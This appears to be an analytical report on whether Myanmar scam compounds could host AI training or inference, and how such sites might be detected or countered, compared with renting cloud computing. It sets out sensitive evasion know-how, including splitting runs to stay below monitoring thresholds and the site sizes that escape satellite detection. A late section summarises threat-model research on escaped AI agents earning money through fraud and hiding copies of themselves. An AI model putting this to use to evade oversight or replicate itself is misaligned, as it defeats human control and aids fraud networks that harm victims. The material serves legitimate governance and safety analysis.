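Splitting a training run across many sites makes electricity much easier to find. A GPT-4-sized run needs 10 MW at a single site, more than Shwe Kokko's old electricity contract provided, but nine compounds could share the run if each used a few large generators to supply 1.8 MW. Smaller sites are also harder to notice.

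But splitting the training across smaller sites takes more chips. Those nine compounds would need 9,000 H100s instead of 5,850, which adds more than $100 million at ordinary prices. With only 100 chips per site, the total would be nearly triple the original 5,850 and would require 160 sites, while the Thai border has only around 30 compounds. Matching Grok 4 would take more than three times as many chips as smugglers probably brought into China in 2024. Someone would also have to run every site, and rival owners would have to trust each other with expensive hardware for months.

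Using weaker chips helps only a little. Ordinary training of a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1,150 GB of memory, which fits on eight B200s but is too much for eight H100s. Two H100 servers could hold the model, or a chain of smaller machines could split it, as in Orion-100B and Agora. But the older chips would still have to do the same amount of arithmetic.

A training run of around 10^24 FLOP is the most realistic for a group of compounds. With only two servers per site, it would take 37 sites and about 590 chips. A group that could get that many chips would find it simpler to do the run with 290 of them in one hall, drawing half a megawatt. The main reasons to split the run would be to keep every site below a monitoring threshold or to avoid losing everything in one raid.

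### Reinforcement learning over many sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites, because most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, and each attempt can run independently. A site only has to run the model and send back the text it produces. One better-equipped site scores the attempts, updates the model and sends out the new weights.

Sites can also keep working while the next version of the model downloads because, according to Epoch AI, the attempts can come from a copy that is often two to five updates old. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025, with more than 800 machines producing attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Those machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that trained the model on the attempts.

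A satellite dish could handle the traffic. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 40 GB of text, roughly what one Covenant-72B site would move in a single round. One terminal could upload it all in just over five hours. New weights for a 32-billion-parameter model total 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter and would take 72 minutes to download at the median US Starlink speed. If the central site trained only an adapter, the download would be far smaller.

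The smaller sites could also use gaming cards, since a 32-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter fits on a card with 24 GB of memory. Only the central site would need specialized AI chips.

Prime Intellect ran its larger follow-up, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, so dividing the work among sites still has disadvantages for anyone who can get a good data hall. For compounds that can't get one, jointly improving a downloaded model at a particular task is much more practical than training a new one. The model's attempts would be easier to score if the task were writing software than if it were persuading a victim to send money.

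## Judging whether a site would be detected, and whether detection would matter

Dividing AI work among small sites makes each one easier to power and harder to find. To detect a site, an outsider has to notice the building, recognise that it is full of computers and then establish that they run AI, and most signs help with only one of those steps.

### Cooling equipment and construction

Epoch AI recognises data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign because it appears as rectangular units with fans on top and its size indicates how much heat the computers produce. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* reports 17 cooling units on the roof of a building with an unfinished shell, at a site with about 16 MW of IT power and 20,000 H100-equivalents.

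The method sometimes fails. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and its model gave 1,500 MW, unrealistic for a building that size. A warehouse can have the same outline as a data hall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises analysts to suspect a warehouse if they see only trucks and loading areas around the edges.

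Construction is easier to follow than operation, because clearing land, pouring foundations and raising a steel frame change a large area over many months. In April 2025 the developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished early that month and the frame was only nearing completion in August. But until the cooling units arrive, such a site could be mistaken for a factory. The Federation's study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack these features.

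Satellite images are also better for checking a tip than for searching a country. Epoch AI usually starts from news, company announcements, social media posts or existing databases. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company was building in the area. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. It warned that many sites below 100 MW could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten's July figure of 15 per cent counted chips instead of computing capacity.

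### Heat in infrared images

A data centre gives off heat day and night, so infrared images can show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day. They doubt that satellites could distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

Each pixel in a Landsat infrared image is 100 metres across, so a 2,000-square-metre hall, enough for 10,000 H100s, would fill a fifth of one. DataCentreNews UK reports that the British company SatVu offers images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, in which the same hall would cover about 160 pixels. SatVu also proposes to monitor steelworks, cement kilns and gas flares, which are all hot around the clock.

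At a diesel-powered site, the generators give off more heat than the computers do. An engine that burns 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour turns only a little over a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so engines supplying 1.8 MW to 1,000 H100s would release about 3 MW of heat. An infrared image of a Myawaddy compound would mainly show its generators, which scam compounds have anyway.

### Detection by size of site

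Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site's cooling equipment becomes distinctive at some size between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 needs cooling towers or a big water-cooled chiller plant, although its hall is fairly small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough to give the site away in most cases.

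A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on the roofs of hotels and hospitals. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. The table also includes the smallest test load and compares each site's power with the 8 MW that Shwe Kokko once bought from Thailand.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling visible from above | What it resembles | Power as a share of Shwe Kokko's 8 MW |
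|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | three or four household air conditioners | any office | 0.2% |
| 100 | a few commercial air conditioners | a shop or small office block | 2% |
| 1,000 | air-cooled chillers | a hotel, hospital or supermarket | 23% |
| 10,000 | cooling towers or a large chiller plant | very few buildings of its size | 225% |

The main test of these limits comes from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate, since a program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, which is equivalent to about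 1,800 to 5,600 H100s at 1.8 kW per chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment makes a site of any size less likely to be detected.

The threshold will also shift as chips improve, because sites are detected by their heat. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI assumes, a site could double its computing capacity in three years without looking any different from above.

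### Electricity and fuel

Most buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data centre's demand is high and nearly flat. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and hospitals also have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so a utility that found a steady load of that size would have a fairly short list of explanations. For a 100 kW load, the list would be too long to be useful, because the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of that size.

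Scam compounds make this sign even harder to interpret because they also operate around the clock. An analyst with Shwe Kokko's past meter readings would probably notice an extra 1,000 H100s, which would raise electricity demand by nearly a quarter. An extra 100 would raise it by 2 per cent, less than a few new office blocks might.

A compound that generates its own electricity has no utility meter, but it still has to buy fuel. A site with 10,000 H100s would need four tankers of diesel a day, which a roadside observer could count. A site with 1,000 would need one every three days, which might not stand out because the town already needs fuel for its other generators. Sales records can identify the buyer. Justice For Myanmar saw evidence that a subsidiary of Thailand's state oil company had supplied fuel to Shwe Myint Thaung Yinn, the militia business that sold electricity to compounds. But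 even complete receipts would show only the total amount of fuel, some of which might go to villages or the black market.

### Purchases and informants

Purchases of AI chips are the clearest sign of AI computing, since few other businesses need them. Scher and Thiergart expect expensive AI projects to leave a financial trail that investigators could follow. But that trail may lead only to a reseller, and estimates of the number of untraced chips worldwide are far too rough to reveal a site of this size. A smuggled order of 100 chips would cost about $5 million, which would not stand out in an industry that takes in billions.

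Informants can report what is inside a building, which satellites can't see. Scam compounds have many potential informants, because they employ thousands of people and often hold them against their will. They also recruit publicly. Red Star News' *妙瓦底电诈园区死灰复燃* (2026) reports that gangs around Myawaddy had posted more than 9,300 job advertisements, about 84 per cent of them for work targeting Americans. One advertisement sought 100 people for a "new centre".

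An AI hall would have far fewer witnesses, since a site with 1,000 chips might need 8 to 12 staff, compared with about 500 at one fraud company in Yulong Bay Park. Informants also make mistakes, as the doubtful claim about a hundred large generators shows. A scam worker who reported a noisy, locked room full of computers could be describing AI servers, cryptocurrency mining machines or the compound's telephone equipment, though a photograph of a server's label would settle which.

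### Training signatures in a site's power draw

Someone who can attach a meter to the supply cable may be able to tell whether the chips are training a model or running inference. During ordinary training, power demand rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, while inference has no such regular rhythm.

The rhythm in a training run's power draw drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar that tracks a changing frequency. In five-minute samples, this method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators were not trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of samples without a large training run. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 per cent when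 the rhythm was stable but only 23 per cent under moderate drift.

A day contains 288 five-minute samples, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per sample would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that did no training. Combining the samples avoids most of these. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised only three false alarms.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. The hourly records that Thailand's electricity authority keeps are 7,200 times too infrequent. Putting a meter on a militia's private generators would require the militia's permission or a technician willing to take the risk of installing it without permission.

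The results also come entirely from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their model on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. Other machines that work in regular cycles can trigger false alarms, and so can some large batches of inference. The method seems best suited to an international agreement under which inspectors already know where the data centre is. It would not detect a fraud group running a downloaded model, since that is inference rather than training.

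### Data centres under water

Underwater data centres are especially hard to detect because the sea hides the building and carries away its heat. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues considered a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150 to 200 MW. They concluded that its heat would rarely be visible from above, because in most coastal waters it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km of the site to pick it up, and the hum of its transformers would resemble that of ships, wind farms and other electrical equipment.

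Building and maintaining the site would be much easier to notice. The site would need 75 to 100 steel capsules of 2 MW each, larger than any underwater capsule whose power has been independently confirmed. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and satellites can track them. Repair ships would have to keep returning, because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. Teague and colleagues judge that even a state would be much less likely to evade an agreement this way than with a site on land. The option is hardly worth considering for a militia, and Myawaddy has no coast.

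### A bright compound in a dark district

The figures from Koopmanschap and Barten describe a site among ordinary commercial buildings, mostly American ones. A hotel-sized chiller plant would be much more conspicuous beside a rice field than in Bangkok. Justice For Myanmar found new compounds south of Myawaddy in 2024 because office blocks had appeared within months among villages and farmland. An analyst could also closely examine every one of the roughly 30 compounds on the Thai border, which would be impossible for all the hotels and hospitals of a large country.

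Justice For Myanmar used satellite measurements of night-time brightness from 2019 to 2024 and found that KK Park brightened rapidly from mid-2022. By contrast, Hpa-An, the state capital, grew slightly darker in recent years. Shwe Kokko brightened steadily from 2019, and Thailand's 2023 power cut had little apparent effect. A town that brightens while its region is short of electricity must have a privileged supply or its own generators.

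Night-light data can miss a computing site because servers don't need lighting. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could draw 1.8 MW and add almost nothing to a compound's brightness. The data can also lead analysts to overestimate power use, since a casino can be very bright on modest power. Brightness is good evidence that a place has reliable electricity and a lot of activity, and it should prompt a closer look at the cooling equipment and generators.

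Closer inspection may still not show what a site is used for. Anyone who finds a guarded compound near Myawaddy with its own generators and rows of air conditioners will assume it is a scam centre, and will nearly always be right. In Abkhazia or Libya, they would probably assume it was a cryptocurrency mine, which has the same steady power demand, heat and fans as a small AI site. Thitkate, a site near Myawaddy, was open ground in June 2026 and had a cluster of buildings by August. Red Star News described it as a suspected scam base, but satellite images alone could not have shown whether one of its rooms held AI servers.

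An AI site of 1,000 chips in such a place would therefore probably appear in satellite images within months, but be mistaken for a fraud operation. With 10,000 chips, the cooling plant and fuel traffic would be hard to attribute to fraud. A site with 100 chips inside an existing compound would most likely go unnoticed unless an informant or a smuggler talked.

### Seen but not stopped

Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but not the response to it, which is the harder part in weakly governed territory. The compounds around Myawaddy were never hidden, and several are visible from the Thai town of Mae Sot, where Chinese officials went to look at them in early 2025. Thailand's security council knew that some border areas were using unusually large amounts of electricity. KK Park and Shwe Kokko still kept expanding for years, because the militia and the junta that could have closed them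 shared the profits.

Even demolition may achieve less than it appears to. Myanmar's government announced that it had torn down 635 buildings at KK Park by 9 January 2026. Residents dismissed summer demolitions in Shwe Kokko as political theatre, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*. One resident quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* said the crews avoided active sites and demolished empty building shells by the river.

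Operators may also receive a warning. Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* reports that gangs south of Myawaddy began moving to Payathonzu in mid-July, after the junta warned the local militia's leaders. The operators of a 1,000-chip hall would have to move 125 heavy servers and would probably abandon the chiller, so a credible threat of closure would harm them more than it harms a fraud gang.

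Discovery leads to action when someone with authority over the site wants to act. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, where the company had permission for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and 12 were visible that October. Shwe Kokko had to stop building after Myanmar's elected government began an investigation in 2020. Construction resumed after the militia reached an agreement with the army and the army seized power.

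A powerful neighbour can sometimes force a crackdown that local rulers lack the authority to carry out. Chinese pressure helped bring about a crackdown on scam compounds in northern Myanmar in late 2023, and tens of thousands of Chinese nationals were sent home. Many of the operators moved elsewhere, including to Myawaddy, which is farther from China. An analyst judging a site should therefore ask which outside power could hurt the site's patron and whether that power cares enough to do so.

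### Whether AI would change the response

Governments mostly leave online fraud to the police, but they might treat an AI site as a military threat, especially if they believed it was training a dangerous model or running one that had escaped human control. A government that had tolerated a scam compound for years could then decide to destroy it.

An attacker can put known data centres out of action. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The Uptime Institute described this as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).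 After further strikes, Amazon expected repairs to take months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

An attacker doesn't need to destroy every server. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. In the March attacks, water from the fire-suppression systems caused some of the damage. A compound would have fewer spare parts and technicians than Amazon, so the same damage would probably keep it offline longer.

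The comparison is weaker on whether anyone would choose to attack. Iran was already at war, and its targets were commercial data centres whose owner and purpose were publicly known. A government considering a strike on a compound would first have to be confident that the computers inside were running AI, which satellite images can't establish. It would also risk killing trafficked workers and a confrontation with Myanmar's army or the patron's foreign allies. Cutting off fuel and spare parts would be less dangerous, but similar measures have worked poorly against fraud.

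Whether detection would matter also depends on how long the work takes. Building a site to train a GPT-4-sized model would take months, and the training would then take about 100 days, so there would be a long time to find the site and intervene. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on eight chips could take an hour. Destroying the servers afterwards would stop the work at that site, but anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model on other machines.

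## Comparing a physical site with rented computing

A weakly governed territory mainly offers a server's operator protection from the police. Its electricity, spare parts and internet links are usually worse than those of a commercial data centre. Anyone who only wants the computing will generally do better to rent it, if a provider will serve them. So far, fraud groups have had little trouble getting access to AI companies' services.

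### What fraud groups use now

Many scam workers have used the free version of ChatGPT. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in the KK Park scam compound, describes a room of several hundred forced labourers, many of whom used ChatGPT to write to Americans. He posed as a Texan cattle rancher and copied his targets' questions into the chatbot to get believable answers. Reuters could not verify his whole account, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among the Kenyans freed from the compounds, and two Burmese men said they had used ChatGPT in other compounds.

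Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), a joint investigation with the US documentary series FRONTLINE, found that scammers were using software built mainly on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) analysed two sets of these tools for C4ADS. KT Smart Translation translates chats in more than 100 languages and has a role-playing chatbot that helps a worker pose as someone else, such as an engineer. The 007TG suite includes a program that drafts automatic replies on 15 messaging and social media platforms and another that monitors the workers.

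KT's role-playing chatbot runs on GPT-4, which is weaker than open models that anyone can now download. A compound with one good server could have run a better model. The compound's managers apparently preferred a weaker one that came ready to use, which suggests that they aren't short of computing.

Strong evidence shows that these tools contain American models. C4ADS downloaded some of the tools and examined their code, although encryption hid which of OpenAI's models the 007TG reply program used. It is harder to say how much of the industry uses them. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that buyers of the tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. That is well under 1 per cent of the $43.8 billion a year that scam groups in the region were estimated to make.

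Individual workers' figures also need care. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, smuggled out records showing he had targeted about 50,000 people in a month. That is about 1,700 a day, but he said he chatted with just over 100 people on a typical shift. Most of the 50,000 probably received an opening message and never replied, so contacting them all would take far less computing than holding 50,000 conversations.

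The compounds may already rent ordinary servers. Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* describes a sample of 202,013 internet connections from devices at four compounds, taken from commercially available advertising data for February 2025 to January 2026. US-registered companies carried one in five of these connections. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* lists Oracle and DigitalOcean, which both rent out servers, among those companies. But the data can't show whether a compound was using them to run a fake investment site, hide its location or just pass traffic through. The data also contain no sign that anyone rented AI chips.

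### How the companies responded

The Associated Press (AP) found no evidence that the companies had broken the law. OpenAI banned three accounts after seeing the AP's findings. Google said it had strong programmes against scammers, and Oracle said it was working with the police. The network companies said they could not see the content of the traffic they carried. Most companies that rent out chips cannot see the content of their customers' traffic either.

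Larger crackdowns have also closed accounts. The Associated Press reports that a US government strike force spent four days in May 2026 acting against scam networks, with help from companies including Google, Meta and SpaceX. The operation hit over 1.4 million email and social media accounts and took some servers offline. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts after a tip from WhatsApp. The network was probably run from the Cambodian border city of Poipet and may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

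These bans are probably little more than a nuisance to fraud groups at present. OpenAI itself observes that large scam centres often respond by starting again with some changes. The worker-monitoring program in the 007TG suite could use more than 20 models and providers, and Di Girolamo points out that this makes it easy to switch if a provider cuts off access. The options included DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, which have open-weight versions that any company with suitable chips can host.

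The software sellers are another weak point. 007TG closed in December 2025, saying hackers had damaged its systems beyond repair. A compound that relied on 007TG would have lost its tools even if every AI company had kept serving the compound.

### The cost of a year's computing

The eight-chip H200 server from the earlier estimates can handle about 1,760 victims and is a convenient unit for comparing costs. Running constantly for a year, it would read 257 billion tokens and write 32 billion, producing about 32 million replies.

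Prices for commercial models vary more than tenfold. At an assumed $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the year's work would cost about $420,000. Providers often discount text that a model has recently read, which could cut the bill by up to half.

Renting eight chips for the year would cost $192,000 at October's actual H100 price of $2.74 an hour, or $247,000 at the advertised median of $3.53. H200s usually rent for somewhat more than H100s, so the cost is probably towards the upper end of this range.

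A smuggled server would cost about $410,000, including the 50 per cent premium reported in China. Diesel would add $35,000 to $89,000 a year, and buying and servicing the generator about $7,000.

| | Commercial model | Rented server | Owned server on diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, 1,760 victims | about $420,000 | $190,000 to $250,000 | $450,000 to $500,000 |
| Each later year | about $420,000 | $190,000 to $250,000 | $42,000 to $95,000 |
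| First year, 100 victims | about $24,000 | $190,000 to $250,000 | $450,000 to $500,000 |
| Time to start | minutes | hours or days | weeks or months |
| Extra capacity | available almost at once | depends on what is free to rent | needs another smuggled server |
| What the provider can see | every message | payments, traffic and chip use, but not normally the messages | nothing |
| Most likely reason for losing it | ban for fraud | closed account or failed payment | breakdown, fuel shortage or raid |

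The start times are rough estimates, and the one for the owned server applies only if a dealer already has a server to sell. The costs exclude staff, which would raise the cost of the owned server the most.

Buying a server would become cheaper than renting after two to four years, depending on rents and the price of diesel, but some fraud groups move every year or two. A group that bought the server would lose the whole $410,000 if soldiers seized it, whereas a renter would lose only what it had paid in advance.

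A small group would spend even less by paying for a commercial model by the token. At the assumed prices, the tokens for each victim cost about $237 a year, so renting a whole server is cheaper only above roughly 800 victims. Groups that stay within the limits of free accounts pay nothing.

The advantage of renting is much larger for a single training run. The 5,850 H100s needed for a GPT-4-sized run would cost about $38 million to rent for 100 days. Buying them from smugglers would cost nearly $300 million, and the buyer would still need 10 MW of electricity.

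Putting a server in an office in a well-governed city is simpler than putting it in a militia's territory. One eight-chip server and its cooling draw 15 kW, which many ordinary offices could supply. The city also has cheaper electricity and better repair services, and in many countries the server would be legal to buy. The owner gives up armed protection, but that matters only if the police know where the server is.

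### What the law requires of cloud companies

For years, US export controls covered the sale of a chip abroad but not its rental over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a data centre could rent computing to customers in countries to which exporting the same chips would have required a licence.

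The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed part of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Myanmar. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

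Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 H100s. Chips in data centres that work together as one system count jointly towards the threshold, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among its own linked sites.

A fraud group would stay far below the threshold, since 760 H200s could handle about 167,000 victims. The threshold is also high for a training limit, because a customer with 760 H100s could complete a run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the strictest limit proposed in the agreements discussed earlier. The rule is aimed at large Chinese AI developers, and it may work well against them while doing almost nothing about scam compounds.

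A broader US proposal has stalled. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared this with the know-your-customer checks that other industries already make. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted. The November 2026 rule covers only large amounts of computing and companies from particular countries.

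Sanctions give American companies another reason to check their customers. The US Treasury has sanctioned the militias linked to KK Park and Tai Chang, two of the compounds in the Associated Press data. But a provider that doesn't know who its real customer is can easily end up serving one of them.

Other governments have focused on fraud itself. According to the Associated Press, Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have brought in rules that can penalise companies for doing too little to prevent scams. The rules mainly affect services scammers use to reach or pay their victims, such as social media, telephone networks and banks, rather than companies that rent out chips. China has proposed a law aimed at businesses that supply infrastructure to cybercriminals. Di Girolamo recommends that AI developers verify each customer's identity before letting the customer's software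 connect to their models, which would affect sellers like 007TG more directly.

### Gaps between providers

Identity checks work best when a few large companies control most of the supply. But in July, viabandwidth (2026), a commercial directory, listed 588 businesses offering AI chips for rent, with capacity in 48 countries. It had used network evidence to verify 157 of them as direct operators. Some of the others may be resellers, so the number of separate places to rent from is probably well below 588.

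There seems to be no public survey of how carefully these businesses check their customers. A company that rents out thousands of chips under a yearly contract will usually want to know who is paying, but it has less commercial reason to investigate someone who rents eight chips for a weekend.

Marketplaces make it harder to decide who should check customers. They match customers with many separate chip owners and handle the payments, so an owner may know nothing about the customer. Decentralised networks arrange rentals through shared software and cryptocurrency, sometimes without any one company in charge. A law can require a marketplace to identify its customers, but it is less clear whom to hold responsible in a network with thousands of owners. But the chips are still in physical buildings, and governments could make their owners responsible.

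Proposals for stricter control usually apply only above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make large cloud companies verify who their biggest customers are, record what they intend to do and refuse unverified customers above the threshold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total computing to US officials or approved auditors twice a year, calculated as follows:

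FLOP = peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak used × seconds in use × number of chips

Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of peak for a year would appear in such a report as about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the strictest proposed training limit. The total would not show whether the customer was a fraud group or a small software company. A customer doing a large training run would stand out, unless it spread the work over several providers. The proposal would therefore require providers to share customer information, which would be valuable to competitors and raise privacy concerns.

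### When the customer is an AI system

An AI system that had escaped human control could not sign a contract or show a passport. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, November 2024) examines whether this would stop such a system from obtaining computing. The paper describes a scenario in which AI agents earn money, obtain more computing and use it to run more copies of themselves.

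METR found no decisive barrier. It estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from 5 per cent of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money. It expected that front companies would often get past basic identity checks. Agents could also use gaming cards, which METR thought made up about a tenth of the world's computing for inference. After consulting specialists, it concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of a scattered network of small clusters from the authorities.

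METR nevertheless gave the threat a lower priority than some others, partly because it was unclear how much rogue agents would add to the harm that people could do with the same models. Other safety researchers have argued that a system capable of surviving on its own could probably do serious damage earlier, from inside the company that developed it, where it might have far more computing and face few controls.

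Critics also disagree about how easy it would be to obtain chips. Some argue that governments would struggle to stop an AI system from stealing money but could more easily stop it from paying for computing. Others argue that governments would then have to control every sale and rental of an eight-chip server, which would affect thousands of ordinary businesses.

Which side is right could depend on the size of the model. An escaped model with 5 TB of weights would need three B300 servers with a fast connection between them, or at least eight H100 servers. Fewer providers offer connected servers than single ones. But three B300 servers contain only about 24 chips, far below the threshold in the November rule. A small enough model would need only one server.

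Britain's AI Security Institute later tested many of the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (2025). The best models of early 2025 could set up servers at cloud companies and copy model weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies of themselves running for long periods. The institute judged that these models did not yet pose a real threat of replicating themselves. Newer models are much more capable, so these failures are weak evidence of what AI systems can do now.

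A physical site would make an escaped AI system depend on human partners, any of whom could switch it off or sell it. An AI agent can set up a rented server by itself, so it would have little reason to use a physical site while renting still worked.

### When a physical site wins

A physical site becomes worth its cost when providers refuse the work. If one AI company refuses a fraud group, the group can usually run an open-weight model on rented chips instead. A developer who wants thousands of chips for a forbidden training run has fewer options, because an order that large attracts attention and every major provider might turn it down. But most compounds couldn't supply enough power for such a run, and a sympathetic government would be a far better host than a militia.

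The second case is when providers close accounts faster than the user can replace them:

cost per day = daily rent + loss from each closure ÷ days between closures

Renting eight chips at $2.74 an hour each costs $526 a day. An owned server that lasts two years costs between $670 and $820 a day, including diesel. If each account closure cost the user $2,000 in prepaid rent and lost work, owning would become cheaper once accounts lasted less than one to two weeks. There are no public figures on how long scammers' accounts last, but their continued use of commercial services suggests that replacing accounts is still fairly easy.

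Owning a server would not protect a fraud group from the account closures that hurt it most. The group would still need social media profiles, email addresses, telephone numbers and bank accounts to reach its victims and take their money. A private AI server in Myawaddy would not have prevented any of the strike force's 1.4 million account closures.

A physical site has the greatest advantage over rented computing in a general shutdown, where governments order data centres to stop running a dangerous AI system or to stop serving anyone they cannot identify. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. An order from Washington could therefore reach roughly half of foreign capacity as well as the data centres on American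 soil. Richardson and colleagues call this an initial estimate, and they use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. Reaching the other half would require many governments to cooperate, but most of them could enforce an order if they chose to.

A compound that already had a server, a copy of the model and a store of diesel could keep running after the shutdown. Two weeks of fuel for one H200 server is about 1,400 litres, or seven drums. The owner would have to prepare beforehand, since buying servers afterwards would be much harder. A user who only needed to run a smaller model could instead put a few gaming cards in an ordinary house, which would be cheaper than a compound and just as hard to find among millions of other houses.
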